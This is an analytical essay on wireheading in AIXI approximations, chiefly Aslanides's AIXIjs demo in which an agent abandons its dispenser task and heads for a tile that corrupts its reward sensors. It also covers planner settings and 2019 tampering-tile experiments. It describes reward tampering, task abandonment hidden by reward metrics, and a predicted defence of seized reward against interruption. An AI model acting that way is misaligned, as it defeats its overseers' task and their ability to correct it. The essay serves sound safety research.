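In an example gridworld, the agent receives one observation bit, which is 1 only on a blue tile, and one reward bit. It has spent eight steps on ordinary tiles and received a reward on two of those steps. To keep the arithmetic short, we give the tree for the reward bit only one bit of context, the colour of the tile. Half the weight then belongs to a tree that ignores colour and half to a tree that keeps separate counts for blue. The agent has never seen blue, so its history fits both trees equally well and the weights stay at one half.

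The tree that ignores colour predicts a reward on the blue tile with probability 2.5/9, or about 0.28. The other tree has no counts for blue and predicts 0.5. CTW's forecast is the average of the two, about 0.39. The calculation does not depend on what the tile does, so the forecast would be the same for a tile that gives permanent maximal reward, one that never gives reward, or one that is merely painted blue.

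This blend can make the blue tile look better or worse than its surroundings. In the example it looks better, because ordinary tiles give reward less than half the time. If six of the eight ordinary steps had given reward, the forecast would be about 0.61 for the blue tile and 0.72 for an ordinary one, and the agent would have a reason to avoid the blue tile.

The agent gives some weight to the possibility that the tile will produce a reward every time, though no more than it would for any other new colour. The KT estimator allows for a biased coin, so each imagined reward makes the next more likely. The tree with separate counts therefore assigns ten rewards in a row a probability of about 18%, whereas a fair coin would land heads ten times in a row about once in 1,000 tries. In the original example, the blended forecast puts the probability of ten rewards in a row at about 9%.

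The planner must also simulate reaching the tile. If the tree for the observation bit ignores context, the probability of seeing blue on the next step is about 6% after eight ordinary steps and 0.05% after 1,000. This probability is the same for every action, so it doesn't help the agent choose a direction. Deeper trees change these numbers because an action the agent has never tried in a particular context has its own counts, but these trees still provide no information about where an unseen tile is.

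If a richer model class included the hypothesis that reward follows what someone types at a keyboard, a Bayesian agent would benefit from testing it, as *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) points out. A context tree records only how often bits follow other bits. It doesn't represent objects such as keyboards or tiles, so an agent using one has no equivalent hypothesis to test.

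MC-AIXI-CTW would therefore most likely discover the tile by accident, which is almost certain to happen over thousands of random moves on a small board. After ten rewards on the blue tile, the tree with separate counts would put the probability of another reward there at about 95%.

By then, however, a permanent tile gives the agent maximal reward at every step, so its choices no longer affect its reward. To test whether the agent seeks the tile, an experimenter would have to restore the world while keeping the agent's counts. The result that Veness and colleagues offer in support of the agent's long-run performance also does not cover a permanent tile, because it assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

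### A ceiling on the tampered reward

The fixed number of reward bits limits how much an agent could gain by tampering. If it took control of the signal and set every bit to 1, it would receive the largest number that the code can express. The table shows that limit for seven of the test worlds. The last two columns are inferences that assume the program adds the smallest constant that makes every reward non-negative.

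| World | Average reward that Veness and colleagues report | Highest reward in the task | Highest reward the bits can express | Average of all expressible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of four cells | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Cheese Maze | 1.28 | 10 | 21 | 5.5 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 10 | 27 | −36.5 |
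| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 30 | 155 | 27.5 |

Even with this ceiling, the agent would have an incentive to seize its reward signal. On the 4 × 4 grid, a seized signal could never exceed the ordinary reward of 1, but it would give that reward on every step, about four times the average from ordinary play. In the Cheese Maze, it could give about 16 times the average. By comparison, Aslanides's tile gives a reward equal to JavaScript's largest safe integer, about 10¹⁶, which would take 53 reward bits to encode.

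The last column shows the reward the agent would expect from a percept for which it had no relevant counts. Each reward bit would then be equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the forecast would be the average of all the numbers the bits can express. That average is 5.5 in the Cheese Maze, far above what the agent normally earns, and −36.5 in Tiger. In Extended Tiger, which has one more reward bit than Tiger, it is 27.5. Whether an unknown percept looks attractive to the agent therefore depends partly on how the programmer happened to encode the reward.

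### Agents that learn their own value instead of searching

Later researchers have tried to reduce the computation the search requires. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment. At each step it estimates how much reward would follow each action if it then behaved as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

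The version they tested still uses tree search, but in the playouts a second CTW model predicts the agent's actions, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW chooses them at random. After 10,000 steps it averaged 1.08 in the Cheese Maze against −1.0 for the original agent, 0.5 against −0.29 in Tiger, and 0.24 against 0 on the 4 × 4 grid. The two agents performed about equally in poker and rock-paper-scissors. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

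The original agent scored 0 on the 4 × 4 grid, collecting essentially nothing over its last 2,000 steps despite an ordinary reward in one corner. Catt and colleagues do not explain the failure, but their settings produce only about 200 random actions in the whole run, compared with more than 8,000 under Veness and colleagues' settings. An agent that can miss the intended reward on so small a board could just as easily miss a tampering tile in a wireheading test, and its failure to wirehead would then mean very little.

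Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the search and the environment model altogether. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its return directly, meaning the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps. The method works as follows:

1. The agent rounds each past return down to one of M levels and inserts it into the history next to the action that preceded it.
2. A return is known only once its H rewards have arrived, so the agent uses at least H separate predictors, each of which works with returns spaced far enough apart to be complete.
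3. For each available action, the predictor whose turn it is gives a probability for every level of return. The agent takes the action with the highest average.
4. With a small fixed probability τ (tau), it acts at random instead.

Kim and Lee prove that, given suitable settings, AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. The proof requires the set of predictors to include the true one, which is demanding because the returns depend on the agent's own behaviour. They also use their method to repair the theory of Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues had to assume that their agent's behaviour was "sensible off-policy", which they conjectured but did not prove. Kim and Lee remove this assumption by adding random exploration to Self-AIXI, though the agent then only comes close to the optimum.

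AIQI-CTW, the version of AIQI that can run on a computer, uses context tree weighting to predict returns. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each. For the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward in all three. But MC-AIXI-CTW had only 200 simulations per action in rock-paper-scissors, where Veness and colleagues needed 5,000 for near-optimal play, and 40 on the grid, where they needed 500. It also ran for only 10,000 steps, while AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000. Kim and Lee say that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation, so the comparison is mainly evidence that AIQI-CTW needs less computation.

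AIQI-CTW has no planner, so it cannot simulate visiting a tile and add up the rewards that would follow. It predicts returns only from those that followed similar histories. A programmer can add a switch to a planning agent's environment model, and the agent can then head for the switch on its first attempt. AIQI-CTW has no environment model to add it to. For an untried action, its forecast of the return is again a blend of even odds and statistics from shorter contexts. The ideal AIQI is less limited, since some of its computable predictors could work out the effects of a switch internally.

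An example from Kim and Lee's proofs shows how this could affect a multi-step route to the reward signal. In a simplified version, an episode gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses one particular button on every step, 0 if it starts with that button and then presses another, and 0.2 if it starts with any other button. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of an earlier policy that completed the sequence only one time in ten after starting it. Starting with that button has earned 0.1 on average, so AIQI prefers to start with another button and earn 0.2. A planner with an accurate model would predict that it could complete the sequence and earn 1. AIQI could likewise undervalue the first step towards a tampering switch if past behaviour rarely followed the route all the way.

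The problem is less serious when AIQI learns from its own behaviour, because it keeps trying neglected actions indefinitely, which AIXI need not do. But finding a route by chance can take a long time. At Kim and Lee's lowest exploration rate, 1%, an agent with four actions randomly tries a particular action once in 400 steps on average, and a particular pair in succession about once in 160,000, which is longer than any of their runs.

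## The AIXIjs demonstration: an agent heads for the self-modification tile

AIXIjs, the browser program Aslanides wrote for his October 2016 master's thesis, includes a kind of test that was never run on MC-AIXI-CTW. One of its demonstrations adds a blue "self-modification" tile to an ordinary gridworld. After the agent steps on this tile, every percept carries an enormous reward. In the run Aslanides describes, the agent stops searching for the dispenser, walks straight to the blue tile and does nothing useful afterwards.

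The agent plans with ρUCT, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, but it doesn't learn with context tree weighting. Aslanides wanted an agent that could solve its maze within about a hundred steps, and he expected context tree weighting to take too long for a practical demo. He therefore gave the agent a model that already contained most of the facts about its world, almost certainly including the blue tile.

### The board and its rewards

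The agent starts in the top left corner of a square board, usually 10 × 10. It can move in four directions or stand still. Its four observation bits show only which adjacent tiles are walls, so it cannot see a dispenser or the blue tile even when it is right next to one.

| Tile | Effect | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The agent can enter and leave | −1 per step |
| Wall | The agent cannot enter | −5 per attempt |
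| Dispenser | The agent can enter and leave | 100 with probability 0.75, otherwise −1 |
| Trap | The agent can enter but never leave | −5 per step |
| Self-modification | One visit changes the reward in every later percept | About 9 × 10¹⁵ per step, wherever the agent is |

The dispenser gives an average reward of 74.75 per step, so the best plan without self-modification is usually to walk to it and stay there. The blue tile's reward is JavaScript's largest safe integer, which is 9,007,199,254,740,991, or 2⁵³ − 1, according to MDN's reference page for web programmers, *Number.MAX_SAFE_INTEGER*. An agent would have to stand on the dispenser for about 120 trillion steps to collect as much reward as the modified signal gives in one.

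Aslanides describes the tile as letting the agent modify its own sensors, which in this set-up belong to the environment. "Self-modification" is a loose name for this, since a dualistic agent cannot change its own program.

### What the agent does not know

The agent's model class is a list of candidate gridworlds that differ only in where the dispenser is. To build the list, the program copies the board once for every tile that is not a wall, puts the dispenser on that tile, and gives all the copies equal weight. A board with 70 open tiles yields 70 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of about 1.4%. Aslanides writes that the agent is "fully informed" about everything else. It knows the layout of the maze, how often the dispenser gives a reward, and that there is only one dispenser.

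Each hypothesis is a small simulation that runs alongside the real environment. When the agent moves, the program makes the same move in every simulation. It then updates each hypothesis's weight by Bayes' rule, using the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the real percept.

Suppose the agent steps onto a new tile and receives −1. This happens a quarter of the time if the tile holds the dispenser, and always if it doesn't. The probability that this tile holds the dispenser therefore falls from 1.43% to 0.36%, and the probability for each of the other 69 tiles rises to 1.44%. If the agent receives 100 instead, the dispenser must be on that tile, so the other 69 probabilities drop to zero and the agent has nothing left to learn about its world.

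This uncertainty is enough to make the agent explore, without the random actions that MC-AIXI-CTW needed. On the 70-tile board, a first step onto an untried tile has an expected immediate reward of about 0.08, compared with −1 for a tile the agent has already ruled out. If the new tile is the dispenser, the agent can stay there and keep collecting rewards.

### How the agent knew about the tile

Aslanides does not say which model he used for the wireheading run. If he used his standard choice, the dispenser-location class, the agent had the blue tile in its model from the start. The hypotheses in that class share the same board settings and differ only in the dispenser's position, so a blue tile in those settings would appear in every hypothesis, in the right place and with its full effect.

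The procedure, as Aslanides writes it, skips only walls, so one of the copies would have a dispenser where the blue tile should be. On a 70-tile board, the agent would then be about 98.6% sure that the blue tile is there, instead of completely sure.

The agent's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It turned towards the tile from several steps away, although its four observation bits cannot show a blue tile at any distance and it had never stood on one. It could only have got the information from its model.

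The arithmetic of the belief update gives another reason to include the blue tile in the model class. On the AIXIjs website, Aslanides explains that his Bayesian agents assume the true environment is in the model class. If no hypothesis contained the blue tile and the agent stepped on it by chance, every hypothesis would give a reward of 9 × 10¹⁵ a probability of zero, and so would the mixture. The update divides each hypothesis's probability by the mixture's, so it would divide zero by zero. JavaScript returns "not a number" for this calculation instead of stopping, and that value would replace every weight in the agent's beliefs, so the demonstration would break when the agent reached the tile.

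All this is strong evidence that the agent knew about the tile beforehand, although I inferred this from the design and Aslanides does not state it. The run therefore does not show whether an approximation of AIXI can work out for itself that its reward signal is open to tampering, because the designer had already supplied that conclusion and the tile's location.

Aslanides considered building the list of hypotheses in two other ways, by varying the agent's starting position or the maze layout. Neither would have made the agent unsure of what a blue tile does, because that would require the list to include some boards on which the tile has no effect.

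In another demonstration, Aslanides gave an agent a strong prior belief that the tiles next to its starting corner were traps. There were no traps on the board, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run. It lost 1 point per step by waiting but expected to lose 5 points per step for ever in a trap, so it never made the move that would have corrected its belief. A false belief in a reward should also determine what the agent does. If its hypotheses contained a blue tile but the real square was empty, the agent would head for that square as directly as if the tile were there.

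### A model with no place for the tile

AIXIjs has a second model, in which the agent has to discover the maze as it goes. Aslanides calls it the factorized Dirichlet model, after the probability distribution it uses to keep count of what the agent has seen. The model treats each tile separately and allows it to be one of four types: empty, wall, dispenser or trap.

The agent learns about walls immediately, because its observation bits are never wrong. If a neighbouring tile is not a wall, the agent starts by treating it as equally likely to be empty or a dispenser. After n visits without a reward, the probability that the tile is empty is

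$$\Pr(\text{empty})=\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

which is 1/2 before the first visit, 2/3 after one and 10/11 after nine. A "dispenser" in this model pays every time. The agent represents a real one, which pays on three steps in four, as a blend of dispenser and empty tile.

None of the four types is a self-modification tile, so an agent with this model would treat the blue tile like any other tile it had been next to but not entered, with an expected reward of 49.5. It might well step on the tile, but only while looking for a dispenser. It would also have more chances to do so than the standard agent, because finding one dispenser does not rule out others in this model. Aslanides found that the agent sometimes left the dispenser to keep exploring.

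The percept that followed would fit none of the four types. The model updates by adding one to the count for whichever type the agent has just seen, so it would have no count to add to. Aslanides does not report trying this model with the blue tile.

So the agent's model either includes the blue tile from the beginning or cannot express it. MC-AIXI-CTW could learn from experience that blue tiles precede high rewards, though it would need many more steps. Aslanides lists it as an open question whether there is a middle ground between models built by hand for one kind of world and general models that learn too slowly to be useful.

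### The search and the walk

Aslanides shows the run in two pictures of the board, one from just before the agent turns towards the tile and one from after it arrives. The agent is AIξ with a planning horizon of six.

At first the agent looks for the dispenser, as its designer intended. Before each move, the planner simulates a sample of possible futures, usually 600, each six steps long. As long as the blue tile is more than six steps away, no simulated future can reach it, so the tile doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent's behavior in this phase gives no sign that it will later head for the tile.

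Then the search brings the agent within six steps of the tile. A simulated future that reaches the tile on its last step now yields a reward of about 9 × 10¹⁵, while any other future yields at most 600, from six rewards in a row at the dispenser. The agent gives up its search and, in Aslanides's words, "makes a bee-line" for the blue tile. When the agent is one step closer, the best simulated futures include two of the huge rewards instead of one, and the advantage keeps growing until it arrives.

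The tile's reward also looks more certain than the dispenser's. To simulate a percept, the planner draws one hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs and uses it to generate the percept. A possible dispenser location gives reward only under the one hypothesis that puts the dispenser there, while the blue tile gives reward under all of them or all but one.

The agent may have to search again for a route to the self-modification tile at every step. The AIXIjs planner keeps the useful part of its previous search only if the last percept left the agent's beliefs unchanged, and an unrewarded step always shifts some belief away from the current tile. The search gets easier as the agent gets closer to the self-modification tile. When that tile is at the edge of the planning horizon, the planner can miss it because it tries only some of the possible routes.

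In the run that Aslanides describes, the agent headed for the blue tile before it had found the dispenser. It gave up a search that might have led to a reward, but it gave up no reward that it was already receiving. The run is therefore a weak test of the prediction that AIXI will sacrifice legitimate reward to gain control. A stronger test would start the agent on the dispenser, with the blue tile a few steps away.

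### Indifference after the visit

In the second picture the board is yellow and black, the colors AIXIjs uses to show that every percept is now maximally rewarding. Aslanides writes that the agent loses interest in anything useful, "as every action is bliss".

The planner still simulates futures six steps long, but the total reward is now the same whichever way the agent goes. The agent used to lose 5 points for walking into a wall and now gets the full reward for it. It would also get the full reward while stuck in a trap.

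An agent's next action depends on how the program breaks ties. Aslanides explains this for an agent that seeks information instead of reward. Once that agent has learned everything it can, all its actions are equally good, so the program picks among them at random and the agent wanders about the board. In the code, the two agents differ only in the line that defines what they value, so the wireheaded agent probably wanders too.

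The reward is so large that rounding errors could also affect the agent's choice. According to MDN, JavaScript cannot represent or compare all whole numbers exactly above the maximum safe integer. The total of six such rewards is far above that limit, so rounding could make one action appear slightly better than another and lead the agent to favour a direction. With or without rounding errors, its choice would have nothing to do with the dispenser.

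If the agent used the standard model, it would also stop learning where the dispenser is. Only the reward distinguishes a dispenser from an empty tile, and once the agent reaches the blue tile, the reward is the same everywhere. Every hypothesis about the dispenser's location then predicts the same percept, so the weights on those hypotheses stop changing, even if the agent walks over the dispenser.

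The usual AIXIjs performance measure would not reveal the problem, because Aslanides scores his reward-seeking agents by the average reward they receive per step. An agent that reached the blue tile a quarter of the way through a 200-step run would average nearly 7 × 10¹⁵, while an agent that did the task perfectly would average below 75. An observer would have to look at the board, or notice that the number is implausibly large, to see that the agent had abandoned the task.

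The agent is completely indifferent to where it goes largely because nothing threatens its new reward. None of its actions can reduce the reward, no person is present to repair the sensors, and no event on the board resets them. The agent doesn't even need to stay near the tile. Theory predicts that AIXI would defend its reward against interruption, but this demonstration can't test that prediction because nothing in it could interrupt the reward. If something on the board could restore the original signal, the agent would again have a reason to prefer some moves over others.

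### A reward too large to refuse

Aslanides writes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward-maximising agent to do, and he designed the demonstration to illustrate this. Given the information the agent had, the outcome follows from its objective. However, the planner might have failed to find the tile because it sampled only a limited number of possible futures.

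If the designer had called the tile a jackpot and wanted the agent to find it, but left its effects unchanged, the agent would make the same calculations and walk to it in the same way. It would then be doing its job perfectly. The run counts as wireheading because Aslanides stipulates that the tile corrupts the agent's sensors and that the dispenser is the real task.

The size of the reward makes the agent's decision much easier. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Aslanides normally uses, an ideal agent on the dispenser would go up to about 3,200 steps without reward to reach a tile that gave 9 × 10¹⁵ per step. No route on a 10 × 10 board is nearly that long. If the tile gave 100 per step, the same as a successful step on the dispenser, the limit would be 28 steps.

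The contrast is sharper for a planner that looks only six steps ahead. Suppose it is on the dispenser and knows of a tile that gives a reward of 100 on arrival and on every step afterwards. Staying is worth about 449 over the six steps. Going to the tile is worth 499 if it is two steps away, but only 398 if it is three steps away, in which case the agent should stay. A board like this would show whether the agent weighs the reward it loses on a detour against the reward it gains. With the reward that Aslanides chose, going to any tile within the horizon is worth more than staying.

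Such a reward would also lead an ideal agent to head for the blue tile even if it strongly doubted that the tile worked. Ring and Orseau's argument, with rewards capped at 1, guarantees that an agent will use the delusion box only if the agent assigns a fairly high probability to the box existing. If an agent gave the blue tile one chance in a trillion of working, a single reward from it would still have an expected value of about 9,000 points, far more than the agent could get from six steps on the dispenser. A program that samples 600 futures would be less likely to head for the tile, because it would almost never sample a hypothesis with so little weight.

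### One run, without a success rate

Aslanides devotes a paragraph and the two pictures to the demonstration. He doesn't say how many times he ran it or how often the agent reached the tile. For most of his other experiments, he ran each agent 50 times on the same board, for 200 steps each time, and plotted the average and the spread, but he gives no such plot for wireheading.

This agent's results vary so much that repeated runs matter. On the standard board without a blue tile, Aslanides found that AIξ sometimes came across the dispenser early and sometimes did not find it within the 200 steps. Whether the agent comes within six steps of the blue tile also depends on luck. So the pictures show that the agent can wirehead, but not how often it does.

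He also reports no control condition. The simplest control would keep the blue tile but give it no effect on the real board or in the hypotheses. If the agent still ended up on the tile in many runs, its ordinary search for the dispenser would explain part of the result. A second control could keep the tile working but remove it from nearly all the hypotheses, which would show how much the direct walk depends on prior knowledge. At least one hypothesis would have to allow for the huge reward, or the update would fail when the agent received it.

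None of this would have taken much computing. Aslanides reports that a 200-step run with his usual settings took about ten seconds on a desktop machine, so 50 runs would have taken about eight minutes. In the notes accompanying the source code, he describes a built-in function that repeats an experiment as many times as the user likes and saves the results to a file.

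## How search depth and sample budget decide whether the tile is found

The planner in AIXIjs simulates possible futures rather than picking out valuable tiles and plotting routes to them. If none of these simulations steps on the blue tile, the agent moves as if the tile were not there, even when the tile is in its model. A simulation that stops one step short includes none of the tile's reward. Aslanides mentions this problem with another of his agents, whose search can miss a dispenser inside its planning horizon if the dispenser is deep in the search tree or the sample budget is small.

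### The odds of a lucky simulation

With five actions per step, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences of six actions. Suppose the planner picks each action uniformly at random and the blue tile is six steps away down a corridor. Only one sequence gets there, the one that goes forward every time. The chance that at least one of 600 simulations follows it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{15{,}625}\right)^{600}\approx 0.04$$

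If the tile is three steps across and three down in open space, it is still six steps away, but the agent can reach it by 20 different routes. The chance that at least one simulation reaches it rises to about 54%. Because walls reduce the number of routes, the planner would need about 10,800 simulations for a 50% chance in the corridor, compared with about 540 in open space.

*AI Risk Demos*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, proposes a demonstration based on this effect. An AI might usually find a good strategy with about 1,000 iterations of tree search but the bad one with 10,000. In the corridor, the chance of finding the tile would rise similarly, from about 6% with a budget of 1,000 random simulations to about 47% with 10,000.

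ρUCT favours actions with high averages instead of sampling uniformly, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, the search may stay close to uniform until it comes across a large reward. If the planner assumes the ordinary reward range of −5 to 100, walking into a wall instead of an empty tile lowers an action's score by only about 0.006. The bonus for an action tried in 120 of 600 simulations is about 0.23 at Aslanides's default setting, so a few points of reward barely affect where the search goes.

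### What Aslanides found about the planner's settings

Aslanides varied three settings one at a time: the sample budget κ, the horizon m, and the exploration constant C, which sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. The defaults were κ = 600, m = 6, and C = 1. He used the informed agent, AIμ, so a wrong model could not cause a poor score. None of these tests included a blue tile, but they show how well the same planner finds an ordinary reward.

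With very few samples, AIμ could not find the dispenser, even though it knew where the dispenser was. As the sample budget κ increased, its average reward approached the best possible, and Aslanides suggests κ = 400 as a realistic baseline. AIξ needs more samples because it draws a possible world at random for each simulation, which adds noise to the averages.

Changing the horizon m had little effect in the gridworld. Aslanides explains that the number of possible futures grows exponentially with m, so a longer horizon does little good without many more samples. He adds that AIξ can often manage with a horizon of only two, because any untried tile might hold the dispenser and there is usually one nearby worth trying. This doesn't help the agent reach a blue tile whose location it already knows. The tiles around it have no higher expected reward than any others, so they give an agent with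 a short horizon no reason to move closer.

The horizon can determine whether an agent finds a reward that requires a fixed sequence of moves. Aslanides also tested AIμ in a "chain" world with two actions. One gives a reward of 4 and sends the agent back to the start. The other gives 1,000 when taken six times in a row, but nothing before then. The best policy therefore averages about 167 per step, compared with 4 for always taking the first action. AIμ found the best policy when the horizon m was at least 6 and never when it was shorter.

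The chain also showed the effect of the exploration constant:

| C | Result in the chain world |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | The agent settled for the small immediate reward |
| 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 | The agent followed the best policy reliably |
| 1, 5 and 10 | The agent found the large reward but often missed it |

When the exploration constant C is very low, the search keeps returning to the first option that scored well, which here is the immediate reward. When C is high, the search spreads its simulations over too many alternatives to identify the best one reliably. The default of 1 is in the unreliable range for this world, although the best value depends on the size of the rewards and the number of actions.

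Unreliable planning is a severe handicap on the chain, because one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chose correctly 95% of the time would complete six steps in a row only about 74% of the time. On a gridworld, the agent can correct a wrong move on its next turn, usually losing only a step or two. If its search misses the blue tile before one move, the search before the next may still find it, as long as the agent stays nearby.

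ρUCT wastes much of its search on simulated futures that go back and forth over the same few tiles. It treats the environment model as a black box that produces histories, so it doesn't detect that going left and then right returns the agent to where it was. In open space, the 15,625 six-step sequences can end on at most 85 different tiles. A route-finding program that detected repeated positions could check all 85 and find the blue tile every time. Aslanides partly blames these circular plans for AIμ's failure to match the best possible average, even though AIμ has a perfect model. Searching over histories is less efficient here, but it lets ρUCT also plan in worlds where the current position doesn't capture everything that matters.

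### Why a longer horizon could still help

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, seem to contradict Aslanides's finding about the horizon. They ran agents in AIXIjs with several kinds of tampering tile and report that the agents sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but wireheaded consistently with "a high enough horizon". They do not give the horizon, sample budget or number of runs.

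One possible explanation is that a longer simulation has more chances to reach a nearby tile. If the tile is six steps away, a six-step simulation can reach it only by a perfect route, while a twelve-step simulation can waste several moves and still get there. One visit is enough because the tile's effect is permanent. The table gives the chance that at least one of 600 uniformly random simulations reaches a tile in a long, straight corridor.

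| Distance to tile | Horizon 6 | Horizon 9 | Horizon 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 steps | 54% | 99.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 steps | 4% | 63% | 98% |
| 7 steps | 0 | 11% | 58% |
| 8 steps | 0 | 1% | 14% |
| 9 steps | 0 | 0.03% | 2% |

For a tile six steps away, doubling the horizon from six to 12 raises the chance of finding it from 4% to 98% with the same number of simulations. Each simulation is twice as long, so the total computation roughly doubles. To reach 98% with a horizon of six, the planner would need about 62,000 simulations, more than 100 times the default budget.

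The table also supports Aslanides's explanation. Doubling the horizon from 6 to 12 steps increases the maximum distance at which the planner has a better-than-even chance of finding the tile from five steps to seven. At twelve steps, the chance is about one in 400,000. The horizon limits how far ahead the planner can search, but the sample budget usually prevents it from finding a tile that far away.

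The two findings are compatible. Aslanides measured reward from an ordinary dispenser, whereas Majha and colleagues measured whether agents reached a tampering tile. If the tile gives an enormous reward, a single lucky simulation can determine the agent's next move. Many more simulations must reach an ordinary reward before it stands out from the noise. This is only a possible explanation, because neither the thesis nor the paper reports a test that varied both search depth and sample budget with the tile at a fixed distance.

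The table also helps to explain why the agent in Aslanides's demonstration walked straight to the tile once it had turned towards it. If a lucky simulation makes the agent take one step down the corridor, the chance of finding the tile again before the next move rises from 4% to 54%, and after another step to 99.9%. An agent that misses the tile has most likely wandered off before any simulation reached it, or found the dispenser first. An agent that has settled on the dispenser is less likely to find the tile, because the search favours futures in which it stays where it is.

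### What the enormous reward hides

After the simulations, AIXIjs picks the action with the highest average total reward. Suppose 120 of the 600 simulations begin with a step towards the blue tile, and one of them reaches it on the last step. The tile's reward raises the average for that action to about 75 trillion, so the agent takes that step.

If the tile's reward were 1 instead, and all other rewards were capped at 1, the same hit would add less than 0.01 to the average. The planner would have to return to that route many times before the average reflected what the agent could gain by following it. The enormous reward therefore makes the planner look more capable than it is, because the planner needs to find the tile only once and doesn't have to estimate its value accurately.

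With a short horizon, even a perfect search can pass over the tile. Suppose an agent that plans six steps ahead can reach a dispenser on its first step and receive an average reward of 0.75 on every step from then on, for a total of 4.5. If it instead reaches the tile on step 5 and receives a reward of 1 on every step from then on, its total within the horizon is only 2. A search of all 15,625 futures would therefore choose the dispenser, although the tile is better in the long run.

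More generally, if the agent reaches the tile on step d, the tile is worth more than this dispenser only when

$$m-d+1>0.75\,m$$

which means that m must be greater than 4(d − 1). For a tile on step 5, the planner needs a horizon of at least 17. There are then about 760 billion possible action sequences, and only one random simulation in 3,125 takes the direct route to the tile on its first five steps. With 600 random simulations, there is about an 18% chance that any of them does so, and one such simulation would hardly change the average.

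A planner with a short horizon could ignore a capped tile because it never found the tile, or because it correctly calculated that the tile was not worth the trip within six steps. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by recording how many simulations reached the tile before each move.

### The maximum reward the planner assumes

The search also depends on β, the planner's setting for the largest reward in a single percept, because a higher β shrinks the averages relative to the exploration bonus. The environment supplies β when the agent starts. Aslanides doesn't give its value in his description of the wireheading demonstration. By definition it should equal the blue tile's reward, but a programmer who reused the settings of an ordinary gridworld would leave it at 100. Aslanides notes that the AIXIjs source code is public and includes the settings for his demos, so anyone repeating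 the experiment can check.

If β was about 9 × 10¹⁵, even the 600 points from six successful steps on the dispenser would add only about 10⁻¹⁴ to an action's score. The exploration bonus would then control the search and make the simulations almost uniformly random. If a simulation reached the blue tile on its last step, the score of its first action would rise by only about 0.001, so the search would stay nearly random. The agent would still move towards the tile, because the final choice of action does not depend on β.

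If β was 100, the first simulation to reach the tile would have given its first action a score of about 120 billion. The exploration bonus in a search of 600 simulations never exceeds about 2.5, so every later simulation would have begun with the same action, even if another led to the tile sooner. When the tile is four steps down a corridor, about 29% of the random six-step sequences that reach it begin with a wasted move, such as standing still. The planner could settle on such a move, so the agent would sometimes lose time on its way to the tile.

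The "bee-line" that Aslanides describes fits the larger value of β slightly better, but a short description of one run is weak evidence. Either value would let the agent wirehead, but the agent would behave differently under each on a board with a capped tile or several routes, so a repeat of the experiment should report β along with κ, m and C.

Aslanides discusses the same problem for an agent that seeks surprising percepts and generates its own rewards, which have no upper limit. Overestimating β has the same effect as increasing the exploration constant. He considers underestimating it more dangerous, because the value estimates can then overwhelm the exploration bonus and lead to poor plans. He chose a high β for that agent and left open whether a planner could adjust the scale while running.

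### How discounting changes the agent's patience

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) used the same planner and chain world, again with AIμ as the agent. It compared three kinds of discounting, or ways of weighing future rewards, over 200 steps.

Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.4 or less per step, the agent always took the small immediate reward and collected a total of 792. With 0.6 or more, it waited for the large reward and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to errors in the tree search when the options have similar values. With Aslanides's usual factor of 0.99, the last reward in a six-step plan still counts for about 95% of an immediate one, so the six-step cut-off would have mattered much more than the discount in the wireheading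 demonstration.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. At one setting, the agent planned on every step to take the small reward now and start towards the large one on the next step, so it never left. Such an agent could keep planning to visit a tampering tile and never go. The result needs some caution because Lamont and colleagues report patient behaviour when the discount parameter was larger and impatient behaviour when it was smaller, but their formula gives future rewards less weight as the parameter rises. They do not explain the discrepancy.

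Power discounting makes the agent more patient as it gets older. For about the first 100 steps, it took only the small reward. It then began to alternate between the two rewards, and by the end it was always waiting for the large one. Its total reward was 15,412.

Lamont and colleagues' discounting experiments needed far more search than the wireheading demonstration used. For geometric and hyperbolic discounting, they ran 10,000 simulations per move with a horizon of 10. With two actions per step, that is about ten simulations for every possible action sequence. For power discounting, they ran 100,000 simulations per move with a horizon of seven, or about 780 per sequence. Aslanides's usual gridworld settings allow one simulation for every 26 sequences.

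Power discounting also caused the same scaling problem as an overly large β. As the agent aged, its discounted rewards became so small that the exploration bonus could dominate the search and make the agent's behaviour erratic. Lamont and colleagues therefore cut C from 0.01 to 0.001 and used more simulations.

None of the runs included a tampering tile, but the power-discounting result suggests that a wireheading test could end too early. An agent with this discounting could know about a distant tile from the start, ignore it for 100 steps and then go to it without having learned anything new.

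## The 2019 experiments with four kinds of tampering tile

In 2019, Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar and Davide Zagami added three new tampering tiles to AIXIjs. Aslanides's blue tile changes only the reward the agent receives, but an agent might also gain by changing the rule that calculates the reward, or by changing what it sees. Majha and colleagues identified six places where an agent could interfere, and they had tiles for four of them. They report that their agents wireheaded as predicted.

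The paper's title refers to "partially embedded agents". An embedded agent is part of the world it acts in, so events in that world can alter it. In these experiments, the tiles are part of the simulated board and none of them alters the agent's program, so it is debatable whether the agents were embedded at all.

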